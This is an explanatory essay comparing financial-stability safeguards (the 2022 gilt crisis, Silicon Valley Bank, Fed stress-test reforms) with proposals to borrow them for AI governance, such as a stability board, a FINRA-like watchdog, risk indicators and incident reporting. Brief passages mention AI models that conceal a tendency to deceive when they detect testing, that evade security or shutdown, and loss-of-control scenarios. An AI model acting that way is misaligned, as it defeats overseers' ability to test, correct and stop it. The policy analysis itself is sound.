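On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Long-term interest rates rose by more than a percentage point within days, and many funds had to sell gilts at once. Their sales pushed prices down further, which forced more sales. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts, and it bought about £19 billion. The pension schemes could not raise cash fast enough, but they were not insolvent, since higher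 rates also reduced the present value of what they owed.

The FPC had identified this risk by 2018, when it published an assessment of leverage outside the banks that covered these strategies and called for closer monitoring. But nobody made the funds hold enough spare cash for a rise in rates as fast as the one in 2022, which was far outside recent experience. Many of the funds were also outside the FPC's regulatory perimeter, in Ireland and Luxembourg, and it could only make recommendations about them. In 2023 it recommended that they be able to survive a rise in rates of about 2.5 percentage points.

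The FPC's case resembles the IMF's before 2008, when economists described a danger in one report and the organisation did little about it. The FPC had been created to prevent that. It did better than the old British committee in that it had at least examined the right funds. Its mandate to look at the whole system made the risk easier to find but did not give it the power to remove the risk.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

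Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from about $71 billion of assets in 2019 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and by the end of the year the unrealised losses on its bonds were nearly as large as its capital. The rules allowed it to leave most of those losses out of its reported capital ratios, so it still counted as well capitalised.

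On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Most deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to hurry. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first but also criticized supervisors. They had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did not make it fix known problems quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr, who led the review, had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he was judging his own staff as well as his predecessor's looser policies.

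A 2018 law raised the main threshold for the strictest rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat many banks in between. Silicon Valley Bank was already under federal supervision, but it had grown so quickly that, under the rules the Fed chose, it would not have taken its first stress test until 2024.

An earlier test would probably not have caught the problem. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years were deep recessions in which interest rates fell or stayed low, and falling rates make bonds more valuable. The invented bank from the earlier example passed its test because its $30 billion of government bonds lost nothing. If rising rates had cut their value by 10 percent on top of its other losses, the bank would have finished with $4 billion of capital against $94 billion of assets, or 4.3 percent, and failed. The Federal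 Reserve, like OFHEO, had chosen a scenario that left out the loss that mattered. Rising rates were a realistic scenario by 2022, since the Federal Reserve was raising them itself.

So examiners saw much of the risk but did not act on it forcefully enough, and they had no stress test that would have corrected them. Two and a half years later, Barr still thought the rules on interest rate risk were unfinished (Xiao, 2025, *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed’s Barr*).

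### Should a regulator publish its models?

American regulators have since changed the tests, though mainly in response to complaints from the banks. Each year's result could raise or lower a bank's capital requirement, and banks could not see the full models behind it. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise the tests, and banking groups sued it that month to get more say. Michelle Bowman, who later became its vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

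In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and scenarios and to ask for comments every year. In February 2026 it froze the banks' stress buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. It adopted the final rules in September by six votes to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026).

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of the rules. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two stress test results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

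Averaging reduces noise, but it also delays the response to real changes in risk. Suppose a bank's ratio falls by 3 points in one test and then, after the bank has moved into riskier loans, by 5 points in the next. The old method would set the bank's buffer at 5 percent that year, while the new one would set it at 4 percent.

Whether to publish the stress-test models is a harder question. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave ten objections, several of which describe what went wrong at OFHEO. Models that need a long public review before every important change may stop changing. Banks will object to the parts that predict high losses but not to those that predict low ones, so their comments will push requirements down. Banks can also buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and if they all do so, they will hold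 the same assets and may fail together. Barr also fears a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the official model and stop developing their own.

Barr's best evidence is that three of the revised models would have predicted smaller losses in the 2024 and 2025 tests, so the banks' capital after the stress would have looked about $115 billion higher. The Federal Reserve replied that changes to the model that predicts banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates.

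Supporters of publication also have a reasonable case. A secret model can be wrong for years without any outsider noticing, and a bank cannot plan if it doesn't know what the rules will require. Bowman said that openness would assure the public that the tests reflect the risks banks take. GARP quotes one answer to the concern about gaming, which is that examiners can watch for changes in a bank's portfolio and respond.

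*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier version of the study by Frame and colleagues, raised the problem long before this dispute. The OFHEO case weakens the argument that outsiders will find the errors, because anyone could read OFHEO's model, and the three economists who wrote about it in 2002 were reassured. But it is not a fair test of the new American rules, because OFHEO was weak, poorly funded and bound by law to a particular kind of scenario, while the Federal Reserve writes new scenarios each year and has far more staff. Anyone can now easily check whether the Federal Reserve's models stagnate by counting how often they change. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, thinks stagnation has already started, since the freeze left banks with buffers that did not reflect their latest risks.

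Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' capital fell by less in the June 2026 results than in any test since 2020. The banks then paid shareholders a record amount. The results may mean that the banks had become safer or that the test had become easier. Barr had pointed out in advance that the proposed scenario was among the milder ones so far.

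Barr would prefer to raise the minimum capital that banks must hold and make the tests non-binding, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, similarly wants examiners to use the tests to look for weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. This separates setting capital from finding weaknesses, two jobs that interfere with each other. If a test sets a bank's capital, the bank will demand that it be predictable, but a test is most likely to reveal something new when it is unpredictable. Higher minimum capital would then protect against whatever the examiners missed. The drawback is that banks would have less reason to take a bad result seriously.

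### A warning about AI borrowing

The FPC's current worries include companies' borrowing to build AI. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the committee calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others.

According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds. These companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Some of the commitments don't appear on their balance sheets because a separate company borrows the money, and the technology company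 supports it with a lease, a guarantee or a promise to buy what it produces.

That could make it hard to see who would bear the losses if AI earned less than investors expect. According to the Bank, falling share prices could force investors who have borrowed to sell other assets, including government bonds, as they did in March 2020. The report gives no probability or date, and the size of the commitments is not an estimate of losses. The report is therefore a warning about vulnerability, which is useful but hard to prove wrong.

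A small test came in November, when companies on the Nasdaq, an American exchange that lists many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week and then recovered part of it. Hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but little of the disruption spread to other markets.

The FPC has limited power to act on its own warning. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported in early November that the FPC had kept its extra buffer for British banks at 2 percent. But the FPC cannot control how much American technology companies borrow or who lends to them. It has also moved towards looser rules for banks. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that a review of British bank capital, announced alongside the warning, will reduce requirements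 and could allow £175 billion of extra lending.

The two decisions are compatible if British banks hold more capital than they need and the risk from AI borrowing falls mostly on others. Lenders in 2007 also thought that someone else held the risk. As of early December 2026, the borrowing is still growing, and nobody yet knows whether the warning is early or a false alarm.

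## Proposals to borrow financial safeguards for AI, and objections to the comparison

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which runs the Early Warning Exercise with the IMF. In August 2026 he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of frontier AI models, especially for cybersecurity. He asked authorities to support the safe release of these models (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

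The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators, so it can do little about AI developers. *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (Noonan and Hertzberg, 2026) reported that in April the FSB was collecting its members' information on Anthropic's Mythos model. In June the FSB proposed 12 practices for using AI safely, but they apply to financial firms. Some people want to build a similar body for AI and to copy several other financial safeguards.

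### A stability board for AI

The best-known proposal for such a board is *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023), which called for governments to manage AI much as they manage threats to the financial system. Ian Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines their approach as finding and reducing systemic risks from new technologies in advance without stifling innovation.

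Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes three proposed institutions. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would assess the state of AI, and an arms-control regime would limit the race between the United States and China. A Geotechnology Stability Board would look for weaknesses around the world and coordinate the response to a crisis. The board would work closely with large technology companies, which Eurasia Group compared to systemically important banks.

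The American authorities refused an IMF examination of their financial system before 2008, so Eurasia Group was too generous in thinking that financial bodies such as the FSB and the IMF operated largely above normal politics. An AI board would probably meet more resistance, because governments see AI as a source of military and economic power.

By December 2026 nobody had created the stability board. In May, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree by 2027 on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, thinks rapid progress may have to wait for an AI crisis. The G20 likewise set up the FSB after a financial crisis, about half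 a year after Lehman failed.

### An American watchdog

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a narrower proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that oversees stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

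Fortune reported that Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. The administration considered a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft order soon stalled. In September the companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

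A single watchdog would prevent the AI equivalent of rating shopping, because a laboratory could not take its model to a more lenient watchdog. But it would still depend on the industry's money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to the issuer-pays arrangement. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means.

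Companies may also design the rules to suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework from OpenAI and found much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, would accept an industry body only as part of a public system.

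### Stress tests for developers and governments

In January 2026, a British parliamentary committee urged regulators to test how the financial system would cope with market shocks caused by AI, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). The Bank of England replied that it was running simulations to see whether AI trading agents would buy or sell together, QA Financial reports.

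*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends a broader test that gives many firms' AI models the same misleading signal. It also recommends that firms whose models are too alike hold extra capital. But *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) warns that requiring firms to use the same scenario could make them more alike. Michael Barr fears that publishing the Federal Reserve's models could have the same effect. A regulator could reduce this danger by measuring how similar firms' models are without telling firms which model to use.

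These tests protect banks and markets. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes exercises for AI developers in which one team attacks and another defends. In one scenario, an insider tries to steal data or models through a laboratory's AI agent. In another, several laboratories' models improve sharply at once. Observers would measure how quickly the defenders recognised the problem, how long an intruder stayed inside, and whether anyone applied the fixes.

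Governments can also rehearse for an AI emergency. The Future Society, a nonprofit, works with officials to test how existing laws would handle one. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and argues that many proposals fail this test. The method requires few resources, but the person who writes the story also decides how everyone in it behaves. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with stress tests, and the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends using several scenarios and having banks and supervisors each build their own models.

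### Indicators with agreed responses

Mehta also wants AI laboratories to take stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous, as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. One of his measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can reach.

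For example, suppose a model's computing power counts as 100 units. An evaluator who scores its independence at 0.8 and its reach at 0.6 multiplies the three numbers to get a total of 48. Another who scores them at 0.5 and 0.3 gets 15. If both sets of scores are defensible, a laboratory will prefer the lower total.

Banks have used the same freedom to lower their capital requirements through their choice of assumptions. Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the crisis, now limits the reduction. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and the bank's own model puts them at $60 billion, the bank must base its capital requirement on at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes that AI laboratories similarly publish a standard score beside their own.

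A second measure counts the hours experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of testing through a public connection count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 300. A third measure records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would lead to more testing, tighter isolation from networks or slower deployment.

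These requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry grew quickly. Mehta proposes guiding the changes with a Capability Surge Index, modelled on the gap between a country's ratio of credit to national income and that ratio's usual level. Bank regulators use that gap when they decide whether to raise capital buffers. As in banking, the regulator could depart from the index but would have to explain why in public. The requirements would loosen when progress slowed, and Mehta thinks this would help them survive changes of government.

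No government has adopted this system. The laboratories have simpler arrangements in their own safety policies, which link dangerous capabilities to planned precautions. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests making such policies part of China's emergency planning, and The Strategist reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security. In the United States, by contrast, Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

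### Compulsory incident reporting

Incident reporting has made more progress than the other proposals. California, New York and the European Union now require it, according to The Future Society. The European rules make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents, but models that a laboratory uses only internally still mostly fall outside any formal rules.

Mehta proposes to close that gap by having laboratories, outside testers and researchers send reports to a government coordinator. The coordinator would look for patterns, such as the same method of defeating safeguards working at two laboratories, and pass each report to a team with a plan ready. The two American agencies he suggests as coordinator have no power to demand reports, so he would start with a voluntary trial.

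After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian agency. A reporting deadline that started when the company found the breach could have removed most of that delay, but it could not have shortened the weeks before anyone noticed the breach.

| Financial safeguard | AI counterpart | Status in December 2026 | Weakness the financial version showed |
|---|---|---|---|
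| Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | Nobody has created it | Most countries could not attend the confidential briefing on risks before the 2013 market turmoil |
| FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Draft executive order stalled | Critics fear its public board members may drift from public priorities |
| Bank stress tests | Crisis exercises for laboratories and governments | Mostly proposals and voluntary work | The main scenarios left out the rising rates that hurt Silicon Valley Bank |
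| Risk-weighted capital | Precautions based on a model's computing power, independence and reach | Proposal only | Banks chose assumptions that lowered their requirements |
| Buffers that rise during credit booms | Requirements that tighten when capabilities surge | Proposal only | Signals from credit and asset prices gave many false alarms |
| Supervisors' records of problems at banks | Compulsory incident reporting | Law in California, New York and the EU | Supervisors recorded problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make it fix them quickly enough |

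### No earlier catastrophe to learn from

Greenwood and colleagues could test their warning signs on 50 banking crises. AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so nobody can check whether Mehta's index would rise before such an event, and any threshold he chose would be a guess.

One reply is that experience helped finance less than this objection suggests. OFHEO estimated its model from 18 years of loans, and the model still failed once lending practices changed. Some safeguards also work without data on earlier events of the same kind, as bank capital did in the 2020 pandemic.

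But no AI safeguard is known to work so generally. Tight security and a tested way to shut a model down would help in several kinds of emergency, though perhaps not against a model that can evade both. The lack of history is therefore a good reason to distrust precise thresholds, but a weaker one to avoid basic preparation.

### Warnings that everyone can hear

The IMF told its members in 2007 that the outlook was good, but there is no such reassuring consensus about AI in 2026, and some of the loudest warnings come from the people who build it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

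This difference makes the comparison with groupthink at the IMF much weaker. The best reply is that the IMF also had warnings and failed to act on them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the loss of control over AI as an increasingly plausible risk that remains unaddressed. Public alarm about AI in general can also coexist with silence about a particular incident, as in the months before Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

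Loud warnings are not more accurate for being loud, however, as the IMF's false alarm about the dollar showed.

### Counting losses and judging models

A bank's accountants can add up its loans, and each loan is eventually repaid or not. Mehta concedes that AI has nothing similar to audit. No market continuously prices an AI laboratory's risk, and AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit booms take years. A model's tendency to deceive people may not show up until deception would help it achieve a goal, and a model that detects a test can hide that tendency.

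Bank losses were also hard to count when it mattered, both in 2008 and at Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators still found rough estimates useful.

That reply is only partly convincing, because supervisors can correct a loan model when borrowers default, whereas an evaluator may never learn that an AI model's safety score is wrong, or may learn it only through serious harm. Mehta himself warns that ratios and buffers could give false assurance by making AI oversight look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. His answer is to test and correct his measures in trials before anyone relies on them. Until then, a regulator would be safer using the scores to decide what to investigate than to declare a model safe.

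### No lender of last resort

Central banks can lend to a bank during a panic, and governments can give it new capital. Kathryn Judge, a law professor who wrote for Microsoft about stress tests, agrees with Frame and colleagues that such support was critical to the 2009 test. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, she notes that Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion to draw on.

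There is no equivalent for a dangerous AI system that has spread. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive research on preventing a loss of control but very little on how to respond to one. He proposes planning how to contain and disable such a system, and how to make infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

The lack of a backstop matters less for tests before release. Announcing that an unreleased model is dangerous does not make it more dangerous, unless the details help attackers, whereas announcing that a bank is weak can weaken it further. The laboratory can also withhold the model, so the finding could be published without a rescue fund in place, though the laboratory might still resist it because of the lost revenue. The objection is much stronger after release, especially once anyone can download the model. Mehta treats it as a reason to put more effort into prevention, and regulators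 should too.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast can also become wrong because people respond to it. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) describes the classic version of this problem, known as the Lucas critique after the economist Robert Lucas. When a government tries to exploit a pattern in past data, such as a link between inflation and unemployment, workers and firms change how they set wages and prices, and the pattern may break down.

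Clayton and Coppola have studied what this means for regulators who use AI to predict financial trouble. They trained a model on data about investors' holdings through 2019, and it predicted trading in the 2020 crash with good accuracy. Their newer version covers nearly $40 trillion of wealth outside the banks. *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (Clayton and Coppola, 2026) reports that in periods of stress, this version explained differences between assets' returns more than ten times as well as traditional approaches.

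*Financial Regulation and AI* (2025) analyzes how investors would react if a regulator used such a model to discourage rushed sales with a tax. In a made-up example, an investor may have to sell a $100 asset in a panic for only $70. The tax discourages selling, which raises the panic price to $85.

| Situation | Investor's loss in a forced sale |
|---|---|
| No intervention | $30 |
| Sale at $85 with a $20 tax | $35 |
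| Sale at $85 with a $10 tax | $25 |
| Sale at $85 by an investor outside the tax | $15 |

The $20 tax makes the asset less attractive to buy, as the regulator wants, but the $10 tax makes it more attractive because the better price more than covers the tax. This is moral hazard, in which protection encourages people to take more risk. It is worst among investors whom the regulator cannot reach, since they get the better price and pay no tax. Coppola adds in Gilson (2026), *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis*, that investors may also move their risks to places the regulator cannot see.

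Clayton and Coppola conclude that prediction helps even when investors adapt, because it lets a regulator target its intervention more precisely. It helps most when the regulator already knows what the intervention will do. This result comes from a theoretical model, and no central bank has tested it in a crisis.

The moral hazard of bailouts does not carry over directly to AI, because laboratories cannot count on a rescue from a runaway model, but the problem of concealment does. Mehta expects that if an index triggers stricter rules, laboratories may rush to pass a milestone before the rules take effect, or hide their progress. They could keep their best models for internal use, where the rules are weakest. Regulators also know much less about which interventions make AI safer than central banks know about lending in a panic, so even an accurate forecast may not help them much.

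A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten separate dangers a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts. If governments respond and halve each risk, the expected number of disasters falls from two to one, and the forecasters will seem to have exaggerated. Forecasters can give one probability with action and one without it, but only one of those situations will happen, so the other forecast can't be checked.

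### Could the lesson justify any alarm?

Some people think fears of AI catastrophe are greatly overstated. They see the comparison with 2008 as a way to dismiss reassuring evidence, by arguing that if experts missed the last disaster, nobody should trust them when they doubt the next one.

That argument could be made for any warning, so it isn't a reason to believe a particular one. Experts can also worry too much, as they did about the dollar and about how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

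Alarm can also benefit the companies that raise it. Mehta warns that only large laboratories may be able to afford compliance, and Steele worries about a system that favours a few established companies and their investors. A government could misuse a reporting system too, for example to punish laboratories that fall out of political favour. Mehta would limit what the coordinator collects and make the system expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

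The best reply to the sceptics is to use 2008 as a guide to how to check institutions, not as evidence of how dangerous AI is. The failures of rating agencies are a reason to ask who pays an AI evaluator, but they are no reason to think human extinction more likely. Sceptics can also support incident reporting, because their case would be stronger if companies searched carefully and found few incidents. A coordinated slowdown would cost far more than reporting, and anyone who proposes one needs direct evidence about AI.
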